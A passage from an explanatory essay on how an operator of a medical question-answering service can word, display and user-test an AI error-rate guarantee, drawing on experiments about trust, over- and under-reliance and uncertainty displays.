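| Voices: women | 1.34 | 1.43 |
| Voices: men | 1.36 | 1.12 |

In every task, the group guarantee widened the gap between the group that gained most and the group that gained least. To raise the success rate for a group on which the model is less accurate, the method has to add labels to that group's lists, and longer lists help people less. For the photographs, the largest gap in success rates between age groups fell from 11 percentage points to under 3, while the largest gap in average list length rose from 0.75 labels to more than 3.

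The evidence is only suggestive. The apparent harm to older people was not statistically significant, and a comparison between the most and least helped groups will show some gap by chance alone. But the change went in the same direction in three tasks, and the explanation fits the earlier finding about short lists. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues recommend aiming for lists of equal length instead. That would narrow the gap in usefulness but bring back the unequal error rates, which matter more to a patient whose doctor treats the list as complete.

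A factuality filter deletes text, while these methods add labels. At the same error limit, a filter would probably protect the user with porphyria better but leave that user less to read.

### What a stated accuracy figure does

An accuracy figure describes a system's past performance and does not change the output. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) measured how much such a figure influences people. They asked 1,994 online workers to predict whether speed-dating participants wanted to see their dates again. For each of 40 dates, the workers made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and could then change their own.

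Some workers heard nothing about the model's accuracy. Each of the others learned that it had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of an earlier set of cases. All four figures were true, because the researchers had built four models with those accuracies. But the models made identical predictions for the 40 dates in the experiment, so workers got the same advice whichever figure they saw.

Workers switched to the model's prediction more often when the stated accuracy was higher. Halfway through, everyone learned that the model had been right on 80% of the first 20 dates. After that, the stated accuracy had less influence, but still some. Paying ten cents for each right prediction made no detectable difference. In a second experiment, the stated accuracy still mattered when workers saw the model get all 20 right, but hardly mattered when they saw it get only 11 right.

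This is roughly how someone should weigh the two kinds of evidence. Sixteen right out of 20 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 56% to 94%, so it gives little reason to abandon a figure of 70% or 90% from a much larger test. But a model that is right 90% of the time would get 11 or fewer out of 20 in only about one in 17,000 such tests, so workers who saw that result had good reason to think the stated figure didn't describe their cases.

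A newer experiment found less evidence that accuracy information changes how people use advice. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 Americans up to 160 photographs of faces each. Participants estimated the probability that the person was over 21, saw an AI's verdict and could then revise their estimate. About half knew the AI's overall accuracy and how often it said "over 21" for each age group, while the rest knew nothing about its accuracy.

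Both halves followed the same pattern. People barely changed their estimates when the AI confirmed a view they already held firmly. They changed them most when it contradicted a firm view, and less when they had been unsure. Someone who trusts both their own estimate and the stated accuracy should move more when unsure than when a firm view is contradicted. If the AI is right 80% of the time for both age groups, an answer of "over 21" should move a person from 50% to 80%, but from 5% only to 17%. Participants may have had a reason to move further than this when contradicted, since a firm first impression of a stranger's age deserves some doubt when another source disagrees. But people with no view of their own have the most to gain from advice, and participants seem to have used it too little when they were unsure.

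### What happens when nobody finds out who was right

Unlike the speed-dating workers, who received a score for the model, a user of the medical service may never learn whether an answer was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how this uncertainty affects reliance, using difficult two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts.

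Participants first answered 30 questions alone and then discussed five of them with an assistant for up to five minutes each. The researchers instructed the assistant, GPT-4.5 in the first two experiments, to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the assistant was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. In the fifth, it disagreed with every participant. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others never did. The table shows how many adopted the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation.

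| Fifth question | Correct answers revealed? | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the participant was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the participant was unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| One the participant had confidently got right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One the participant had confidently got right | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the assistant's record made no significant difference. In the last row, nearly half of the people whose assistant had been wrong four times gave up a correct answer on its advice, despite having been about 95% confident on average. In the second experiment, participants rated the always-wrong assistant as wrong more often than the always-right one, but they followed both equally.

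Feedback helped people avoid bad assistants, but it could also mislead them. In the third row, the assistant argued for a false answer every time, and two thirds of the people who had seen it get four questions right accepted the false answer. Four successes are weak evidence of reliability, since an assistant that is wrong half the time gets four in a row right about 6% of the time.

Conversation added to the effect. When people saw only a hint, "The correct answer is" followed by the option, instead of having a conversation, between 16% and 19% of those without feedback gave up their correct answer. In a fourth experiment, AI advisers were more persuasive than human ones from the first conversation, before either had a track record. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in AI and lose it when they see errors.

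These assistants had instructions to deceive, and people often get the questions wrong, so the percentages are weak evidence about everyday use. Participants also had no accuracy figure and knew only that the adviser might not always be correct. A published error rate could in principle replace some of the missing feedback, because it comes from an operator who did check the answers. The speed-dating experiments suggest that people would take some notice of it, though a two-way prediction with no argument is easier to resist than a fluent explanation.

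### Signals attached to parts of an answer

An operator can also mark the doubtful parts of an answer, using scores like those a factuality filter computes for each claim. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people who did not work in medicine eight hard medical questions with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw only the answers. The second also saw a single uncertainty score for each answer, and the third saw a diagram of the arguments for and against each answer, with a score for each argument. The fourth saw the answers with uncertain words shaded red. Everyone could open links or search the web before deciding.

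| Display | Agreed with the AI | Opened a link | Searched the web | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 67% | 56% | 34% | 66% |
| One score for the answer | 66% | No significant change | No significant change | 62% |
| Score for each argument | 67% | 32% | 25% | 65% |
| Shading on each word | 73% | No significant change | No significant change | 65% |

Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more, with no sign that the increase was limited to its correct answers. Scoring each argument left agreement unchanged, but people checked outside sources less and became less confident in their own answers. None of the displays significantly changed accuracy.

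The fall in web searches is less worrying because people seem to have dropped mostly searches they didn't need. With the argument diagram, they searched on 34% of the questions the AI had answered wrongly and 16% of those it had answered correctly. The overall rate without any display was also 34%. However, people opened fewer links, and their better-targeted searches did not lead to more right answers.

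The experiment can't show that the size of the marked unit caused these differences. The word scores came from the probabilities GPT-4o-mini assigned to each word it produced, while the other scores came from asking the model to state its confidence. The displays also looked different, and a diagram of arguments may reassure people just because it looks thorough. Villavicencio and colleagues chose common methods and did not select answers for the quality of their scores. They note that such scores are often overconfident. Better-calibrated scores might have led to better decisions, or at least made agreeing with the AI less harmful.

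### Three reasons for setting a rate aside

Some people give an accuracy figure too little weight. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge found that people were less willing to use medical care from an AI than from a human provider, partly because they believed an AI would overlook what was unusual about them. The reluctance was stronger in people who saw themselves as more unique, and it disappeared when the care was for somebody else.

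Under a marginal guarantee, the porphyria user can reasonably believe that the average doesn't apply to them, because their disease is associated with more errors. The belief isn't reasonable for someone who only feels different. If an average can't apply to an unusual person, it can't apply to an unusual friend either, yet the participants were willing to let an AI treat other people. A doctor's record is also an average over patients, so the objection counts against the AI only if the doctor makes better use of the patient's details. That is often plausible when the doctor can examine the patient and the AI gets only one typed question.

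The reluctance also disappeared when the AI's care was described as "personalised". If an operator with only a marginal guarantee used that word, it would remove a patient's caution without changing anyone's error rate.

People may also disregard an error rate after seeing a mistake. As Yin and colleagues recount, Berkeley Dietvorst and others found in 2015 that people stop trusting an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it predicts better than humans do. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. With a 16.7% error rate among visible answers, a user of the medical service who sees six answers has about a two in three chance of seeing at least one error, so a single error doesn't show that the published rate is wrong.

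Finding out that one answer was right or wrong should still change the user's estimate a little. Suppose a user thinks it 90% likely that the 16.7% error rate holds for their kind of question, and 10% likely that their true rate is 50%. They should then expect a 20% chance of error. One wrong answer raises that to 25%, while one right answer lowers it only to about 19%. Three wrong answers in a row raise it to 42%. Trust can therefore reasonably fall more after an error than it rises after a success, as it did in the chatbot experiment by Warren and colleagues. Giving up the service after one error is a mistake if the alternative is worse, but not if the error reveals a cause that will recur, such as a reference book that lacks this year's warnings.

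Third, some people accept the rate but still refuse to act on it. In 1992 the psychologist Gary Wells asked mock jurors about a bus accident in which the only evidence against a company was that it ran 80% of the buses in the area. They thought there was about an 80% chance that one of its buses was responsible, but few would hold the company liable. They were much more willing to do so when the evidence came from a witness who was right 80% of the time. Psychologists call this the Wells effect, and it resembles the reluctance to make Alfred pay for the rodeo.

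Many philosophers think the jurors were right to be reluctant about a verdict. The same reluctance gives a user of the medical service good reason to look for evidence about the particular answer, especially when an error could put someone in hospital. But it doesn't justify throwing the answer away when a student wants search terms, because a false lead would do the student little harm.

The same preference for case-specific evidence can lead people to give too much weight to a weak signal. A user may find word shading more convincing than an error rate measured on other people's questions because the shading comes from the answer itself, even if the operator has never tested how often unshaded claims are wrong.

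### When people rely too much and when too little

People can rely on answers both too little and too much in the same task. In one question-answering experiment, *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reported under-reliance at 41% and over-reliance at 35%. People who show no bias in either direction on average may still be rejecting correct answers and accepting incorrect ones.

What people already know seems to affect whether they more often reject correct advice or accept wrong advice. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams with AI partners. Most of the players already had views of their own and were used to defending them. On some questions, a team agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AI systems with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. By the researchers' count, teams missed 3.9% of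 their opportunities to adopt a correct suggestion and gave up a correct answer for a wrong one 1.7% of the time.

Teams were most likely to stick with a wrong answer when one AI system repeated it. In those cases, they failed to adopt the other system's correct suggestion 64.5% of the time. Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. But the teams had some reason to keep their answer, because two of the three answers agreed. The confidence scores were barely better than chance at identifying the right answer when humans and AI disagreed.

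The same players, who were too resistant to the AI when they could compare its answer with their own, were too patient with it when they had to decide before seeing its answer. On other questions, an AI partner could answer for the team without asking, and a wrong answer could lose the team points. Teams could silence it, and eight of the nine gained by doing so, but 73% of these decisions came later than they should have.

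The students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues often gave in to the assistant, especially when they were unsure and had no feedback. They did so less often when they had started out confident or had seen the assistant fail.

These comparisons mix several differences. The quiz players knew more, competed for points and saw two AI systems, while the students faced an assistant that was trying to persuade them. The comparisons still give some reason to expect that a patient asking about an unfamiliar drug will rely too much on the medical service, and that a pharmacist with a firm opinion will rely on it too little. A prominent "90%" could worsen the patient's over-reliance and partly correct the pharmacist's under-reliance. None of these experiments showed both kinds of user the same guarantee and recorded who then checked the answer.

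## Wording, displaying and testing the guarantee

Suppose the medical service's marketing department shortens the label to "90% certified accurate" so that it fits on a phone screen. The operator still has the audit results and could show the painkiller user this instead:

> Nobody has checked this answer. In our September 2026 test of version 4.1, 12 of every 100 answers we showed about common conditions contained at least one false claim, and 88 contained none. Before combining medicines, read the leaflet or ask a pharmacist.

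A link would open the details:

> We tested 1,000 questions from users. Reviewers compared every claim with the 2026 edition of a drug reference book. We withheld 400 answers and did not count them in the figures above. The rate for common conditions comes from 500 answers, and the true rate is probably between 9 and 15 in 100. We have not tested questions about medicines too new to be in the reference book.

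### What each change is for

| "90% certified accurate" | New statement | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "accurate" | "contained at least one false claim" | Names the event, so that nobody takes 90% as the share of the text that is true |
| No group | "answers we showed about common conditions" | Gives the denominator and the kind of question, and leaves out withheld answers |
| "90%" | "12 of every 100" | Uses the best available rate for this answer |
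| "certified" | "Nobody has checked this answer" | Corrects the belief that a confident system has already verified its answer |
| No date or version | "September 2026 test of version 4.1" | Lets a user or auditor see when the figure has gone out of date |
| No advice | "read the leaflet or ask a pharmacist" | Tells the user what to do about a risk that is too high for a drug combination |

The new label leaves out the guarantee because the proved 10% limit counts withheld answers as correct. The operator can put the limit in the details, with a note explaining how it counts withheld answers. The 12 is a test result, so the word "guaranteed" shouldn't appear next to it.

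An operator with no breakdown by condition would write "17 of every 100 answers we showed". The phrase "answers like this one" is shorter than "answers about common conditions", but readers would have to guess how the answers are alike. The user with porphyria might reasonably assume it meant answers about porphyria.

### A settlement over how a rate was calculated

In September 2024 the state of Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, whose AI product summarises patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals were sending the company patient data in real time. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of "<1 per 100,000", where a hallucination is a false statement that a model makes up. The Texas Attorney General found that the company's accuracy figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals.

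The settlement, an Assurance of Voluntary Compliance, requires Pieces to disclose what the measure means and how the company calculated it whenever it advertises a figure of this kind. Pieces must also tell customers about known or reasonably knowable harmful uses of its products. Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024), a law firm's note for health companies, reports that the settlement involved no payment. Pieces denied any wrongdoing, and no court has ruled on the dispute. The company told HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately, and it also objected that the industry has no common classification of hallucinations.

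The lack of a common classification is a good reason to require a definition. A hospital can't tell from "<1 per 100,000" which errors count as severe, or whether the 100,000 are summaries, sentences or patients. The method matters just as much for a rate this low, because a company would have to check about 300,000 outputs and find no severe errors to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100,000 contain one. The medical service would meet both requirements, because it defines an error and describes how reviewers looked for it.

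### Counts, percentages and words

The evidence that counts are easier to understand than percentages is strongest for problems in which people must combine several figures, such as working out how likely a woman with a positive mammogram is to have breast cancer. In experiments that Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage published in 1995, participants reasoned correctly in 46% of such problems when the figures were counts and in 16% when they were probabilities. Counts may have no advantage in the simpler task of reading a single error rate. In a randomised trial of nearly 3,000 American adults that Steven Woloshin and Lisa Schwartz published in 2011, people understood the benefits and harms of drugs slightly better from percentages than from counts.

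A better reason to use a count on this label is that it makes the writer name a group. "12 of every 100" needs a noun, while "12%" can appear without one, like the 30% in a rain forecast. The operator should also use the same denominator throughout. In a 1997 study by Kimihiko Yamagishi, people rated a disease that kills 1,286 of every 10,000 people as more dangerous than one that kills 24 of every 100, although the second is nearly twice as deadly. A user who saw "60 of 500" on one answer and "40 of 100" on another could make the same mistake.

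The choice between "88 right" and "12 wrong" can also change decisions. In 1982, Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. The share choosing radiation was 18% when the figures counted survivors and 44% when the same figures counted deaths. The label therefore gives both numbers. The forecast results also support this, since the students who also saw the chance of no rain made fewer errors. The label puts the false claims first because they are the reason to check.

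Words such as "unlikely" are shorter than either format, but people disagree about what they mean. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) summarises research showing that the worst case is "possible", where human readings cluster near 0% and near 50%. A label that said "errors are possible" could leave one reader expecting almost none and another expecting them in about half the answers.

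### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Operators may worry that a range such as "between 9 and 15 in 100" will make them look incompetent. The main evidence comes from *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020), which reports four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth experiment on the BBC News website. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read an estimate of UK unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only the estimate, while others also saw a range or a sentence saying the figure was somewhat uncertain.

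| What people read | Trust in the number (1 to 7) | Trust in the report's writers (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and "it could be somewhat higher or lower" | 3.51 | 4.19 |

Across the four experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, and the vague sentence lowered it by 0.55. The range had no detectable effect on trust in the source. On the BBC website, 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Those who read "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" thought the figure was less certain than those who read only "3.9%", but trusted it about as much.

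Later work broadly agrees. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) showed 10,519 people in 12 countries an estimate that 17% of people in their seventies who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and adding a vague sentence about uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. Only the vague sentence reduced trust in the source, by 0.12 points. In a second study of 2,309 people in the UK, a range had no significant effect on trust for either current or predicted deaths. Uncertainty never raised trust in either study, so an operator shouldn't expect disclosing it to do so. Kerr and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a range around predicted COVID-19 deaths did reduce trust in scientists.

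This is good evidence for writing "between 9 and 15 in 100" instead of "this figure may vary". It is weaker evidence about the label as a whole, because admitting that 12 of every 100 answers contain a false claim is a bigger concession than putting a range around an unemployment figure. Some people will probably trust the service less, which would be an improvement for anyone who had assumed that all its answers were right.

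Readers may also overlook how wide a range is. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range, readers didn't find the number noticeably more or less uncertain. Users might therefore be no more alarmed by a range of 3 to 56 in 100, which two errors in ten answers would give, than by a range of 9 to 15 in 100. For a group that small, the operator would do better to write "we have tested too few answers of this kind to give a rate".

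### When the model explains its own label

If a user asks the chatbot what the label means, the chatbot may put the figures into words. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested nine language models on a similar task. Each model received 100 simulated risk estimates for an event such as a flood or a patient's cancer. It chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was. The simulated predictions varied in both likelihood and certainty, so the second choice was roughly like distinguishing a 12% estimate based on 50 cases from one based on 950.

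The score ran from 0 to 1 and measured whether stronger phrases went with higher figures. GPT-5.4, the best of the nine models, scored 0.96 for likelihood but only 0.37 for certainty, where it used only a few moderate phrases. The models did no better when they were given the summary figures instead of having to work them out. The certainty score is somewhat harsh, because it penalises a model for never using some of the phrases, and "completely uncertain" would have been a strange way to describe any of these predictions. Under another scoring method, GPT-5.4 scored 0.57 for certainty, still far below its score for likelihood.

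Models also interpret probability words a little differently from people. Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models to put numbers on 11 expressions and compared the results with averages from 20 human studies. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people, but they put "possible" at about 51%, compared with about 37% for people, and most gave "unlikely" a higher probability than people do. An error described as "unlikely" could therefore mean a different level of risk to a user than to a model.

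The safest course is for the operator to write the explanation and the service to display it word for word. If users can ask follow-up questions, the reply should repeat the count and its group before any paraphrase. The operator also needs to test whether the model, when pressed, describes the 12 as its confidence in this particular answer.

### Four ways to use the guarantee

The operator can show every user the same figure, vary it by type of question, attach a signal to each answer or claim, or show nothing and let the system act on the figures. The table shows what two users would see under each design. The third row assumes that the service has built in the clinic administrator's source-checking tool and that the tool raised no flag.

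| Design | User asking about a common condition | User asking about a rare condition |
|---|---|---|
| One label for the whole service | "17 of every 100 answers we showed contained a false claim" | The same |
| A label for each type of question | "12 of every 100 answers about common conditions" | "40 of every 100 answers about rare conditions" |
| A signal for each answer | "No problem found. 3 of every 100 such answers were still wrong" | "No problem found. 13 of every 100 such answers were still wrong" |
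| No display | The answer alone | "A pharmacist will reply to your question" |

A single label rests on the largest sample and is hard to mistake for a judgement about one answer, but it hides differences that should change what people do. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which students solved visual puzzles with help from an AI. The students saw a label putting the AI's past accuracy at about 76%, but two models supplied the answers. One had been right on 87.9% of a large test set and the other on 10 of 16 puzzles, or 62.5%, so the label matched neither result. With only 16 puzzles, the second model's true accuracy could have been from about 35% to 85%.

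Some operators explain the system's limitations once, before people start using it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested this on 418 people in the UK, who rated an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Before starting, some saw no examples, while others saw confident predictions, unsure predictions or one of each. A fifth group also saw that blurring or rotating a photograph could greatly change the AI's verdict on the same lesion. The fifth group's ratings of individual predictions differed from those of people who had seen no examples, but their answers to a general questionnaire on trust did not reliably differ. It made no difference whether the examples were confident or unsure.

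Participants' ratings did not become more accurate over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because they never learned the correct diagnoses. The set of cases they saw affected how well their ratings matched the AI's performance much more than the introduction did. Ventura and colleagues suggest that people noticed differences in the quality of the predictions, but the way the study measured accuracy may explain part of this result. If everyone gives ratings of about 70%, those ratings will be close to the truth for a set on which the AI is right 70% of the time and far from it for the other sets. The study gives an operator little reason to rely on an introductory page. It recorded only ratings, so it provides no evidence on whether people would have acted differently.

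A separate label for each type of question would show the porphyria user the higher rate, but the operator has to check enough answers of each type and assign new questions to the right type. If the system filed the porphyria question under "pain relief", the user would see a rate of 12 instead of 40. Showing the type on the label, as in "answers about common conditions", gives that user a chance to notice the mistake.

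Signals on individual claims can direct people's attention to the most likely errors. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two such displays in an experiment with 18 people aged 18 to 26, who prepared AI-written background material for a teammate and could check only five items. One display labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support. The other, also called U-Lens, marked specific doubtful details, ranked them, explained each concern and suggested how to check it. With sentence labels, people used an average of 1.75 of their five checks on items without errors, compared with 0.13 with U-Lens. The whole task took 29 minutes with the labels and 22 with U-Lens. People judged the checked items correctly 72.5% of the time with U-Lens and 62.5% with the labels, but this difference was not statistically significant.

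Wasting fewer checks is useful, but people may still have missed errors. Six participants worried that the marks broke up their reading or narrowed their attention, and one said, "I did not read the unmarked content very carefully". The researchers had also excluded texts with almost no errors. On a more accurate text, the same number of marks would probably lead to more wasted checks.

A detailed signal can also look more specific to one answer than it is. "No problem found" and a score of 97% both rest on how often answers with the same signal were wrong in a test, though they appear to be findings about the painkiller answer. The operator can reduce the risk of this misreading by giving that rate with the signal, as in the table. If nobody has measured the rate, the operator shouldn't show the signal, because shading individual words has led people to agree with an AI more without making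 them more accurate.

The fourth design gives users nothing to read, so they can't misread it. In a separate puzzle study by Cohen and colleagues, people who saw the AI's probabilities for each option chose the right answer 60.5% of the time. The researchers calculated that accuracy would have been 69.5% if the system had kept the AI's answer whenever its first choice was far ahead of its second, and the person's answer otherwise. They did this afterwards using the same people's responses, so the rule still needs to be tested on new ones.

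If the medical service sent every question about a rare condition to a pharmacist, it would refer 400 of every 1,000 questions, 300 of which the filter would have left unanswered anyway. The error rate among the answers users still saw would fall from 16.7% to 12%. But the operator would then be choosing one level of risk for everybody. A student looking for search terms would wait for a pharmacist unnecessarily, while the painkiller user would get an answer with a 12% chance of error and no warning. People may also assume that a service that withholds doubtful answers has verified the rest.

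The medical service could combine these designs by sending questions about rare conditions to a pharmacist and putting the label for common conditions on answers to the rest. That seems better than any one design alone if the service has enough pharmacists, but only a test on users can show whether they would understand the label and act on it.

### Testing whether people understand it

The test should compare the new label with the old one and with no label. Participants can answer a few questions while looking at the label.

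| Question | Right answer | Misreading it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Out of 100 answers about common conditions, how many contained a false claim? | About 12 | Missing the rate altogether |
| Does the label mean that 12% of the claims in this answer are false? | No | Taking the rate as a share of the text |
| Has someone checked this answer? | No | Taking the label as verification |
| If you know nothing else about this answer, is 12 in 100 a reasonable estimate of the chance that it contains a false claim? | Yes | Dismissing the rate as being about other people |
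| Your leaflet contradicts the answer. Is the chance still about 12 in 100? | No, it is higher | Taking the rate as proved for this answer |
| Does the 12 apply to questions about rare diseases? | No | Ignoring the group |

The questions need a "don't know" option, and some of the statements should be true. Otherwise, guesses can look like misunderstandings, as they may have in the survey on confidence intervals. The fourth question is there partly to detect a label that only makes people reject every use of the figure.

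The operator should also show different people different numbers. If people check no more often when the label says "40 in 100" than when it says "12 in 100", they are probably responding to the presence of a warning and ignoring the rate.

### Counting right and wrong answers separately

The test should also record whether participants use, check or discard each answer when they see a mix of right and wrong answers without knowing which is which. The operator needs both the share of right answers that participants used and the share of wrong answers that they checked or discarded, because a display that makes people more suspicious of everything lowers the first and raises the second.

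The experiments by Cohen and colleagues show how much a single figure can leave out. In the puzzle study, each student solved ten puzzles with an AI that was right on six. Some students saw a written explanation with each AI answer, while others saw the AI's probabilities for all the options. Another study used the same design with reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

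| | Puzzles, explanations | Puzzles, probabilities | LSAT, explanations | LSAT, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the AI's answer when it was right | 84.2% | 75.8% | 89.2% | 55.0% |
| Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | 16.2% | 37.5% | 47.5% | 35.0% |
| Right answers overall | 57% | 60.5% | 72.5% | 47.0% |
| Trust rating (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 4.54 | 4.45 | 4.00 |

On the puzzles, overall accuracy was less than 4 points higher with probabilities than with explanations. Students who saw probabilities recovered from the AI's errors more than twice as often, but they also missed more of its right answers. Overall accuracy therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong in the test. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 88% of the time, like the medical service on common conditions, they would be right about 71% of the time with probabilities and 76% with explanations,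 which reverses the order found in the experiment.

Which display is better also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If 12 of 100 answers are wrong, people would fail to correct about 10 errors with explanations and 7 or 8 with probabilities. They would miss about 14 right answers with explanations and 21 with probabilities. Probabilities would therefore be better if an uncorrected error did more than about three times as much harm as a missed right answer. That is likely for drug combinations and unlikely for search terms.

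Trust ratings are no substitute for these counts. On the LSAT questions, students trusted the AI slightly more when it showed probabilities than when it showed explanations written by experts (4.00 against 3.80), but they answered fewer questions correctly (47.0% against 55.5%). In the study with the 76% label, 27 students reported their confidence before seeing the AI's answer, after seeing it, and again after an explanation. Seeing the answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% with little change in confidence, and the explanation then raised their confidence with little change in accuracy. Asking about trust in several ways adds little, since participants in the skin-lesion experiment gave nearly identical ratings for trust, trustworthiness and estimated accuracy.

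The puzzle results are too uncertain to show that probabilities help people catch errors. Only 20 students used each display, so 16.2% and 37.5% correspond to 13 and 30 successes out of 80. Differences across the four AI displays were not statistically significant for recovery from errors (p = 0.055) or agreement with right answers (p = 0.21). Cohen and colleagues did not calculate in advance how many participants they needed. The explanations and the probabilities also came from different AI models, which may have made different kinds of mistakes.

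The LSAT results favour explanations, and there the difference in accuracy was significant. But the paper gives identical test statistics for accuracy and for recovery from errors, so one set may be a copying mistake. The LSAT probabilities were also often very high when the AI was wrong, so they would have been a poor warning. An operator can't assume from these studies that either format will work for medical questions.

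The measure of recovery was also strict, because a student who rightly rejected the AI's answer but then chose another wrong one counted as a failure. For the medical service, phoning a pharmacist about a false answer should count as a success even if the user doesn't know the right answer.

An operator needs a fairly large test to detect a modest improvement. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50% in the share of wrong answers that users reject, the test needs about 385 independent decisions on wrong answers for each version of the label. Decisions by the same person tend to be similar, so 97 people judging four wrong answers each would not be enough.

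A test with the natural mix of 12 wrong answers in every 100 would require more than 3,000 decisions per version. Testers can reduce that number by including more wrong answers than usual, but then the label no longer matches what participants see. Showing each person only a few answers and withholding the results until the end helps with this mismatch. The operator can then weight the two shares to reflect the 12% error rate, though people might still behave differently in a long series of mostly right answers.

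Some of the test questions should fall outside the tested population. One could be about a painkiller approved last month. Half the participants would see the usual label, and the other half would see "we have not tested answers about this medicine." If both groups accept the answer equally often, the warning has failed. Another could be the porphyria question, shown with the label for common conditions as if the system had misclassified it. The operator would learn how many people notice that the figure isn't about their disease, and whether those who notice check the answer or act on it without checking.
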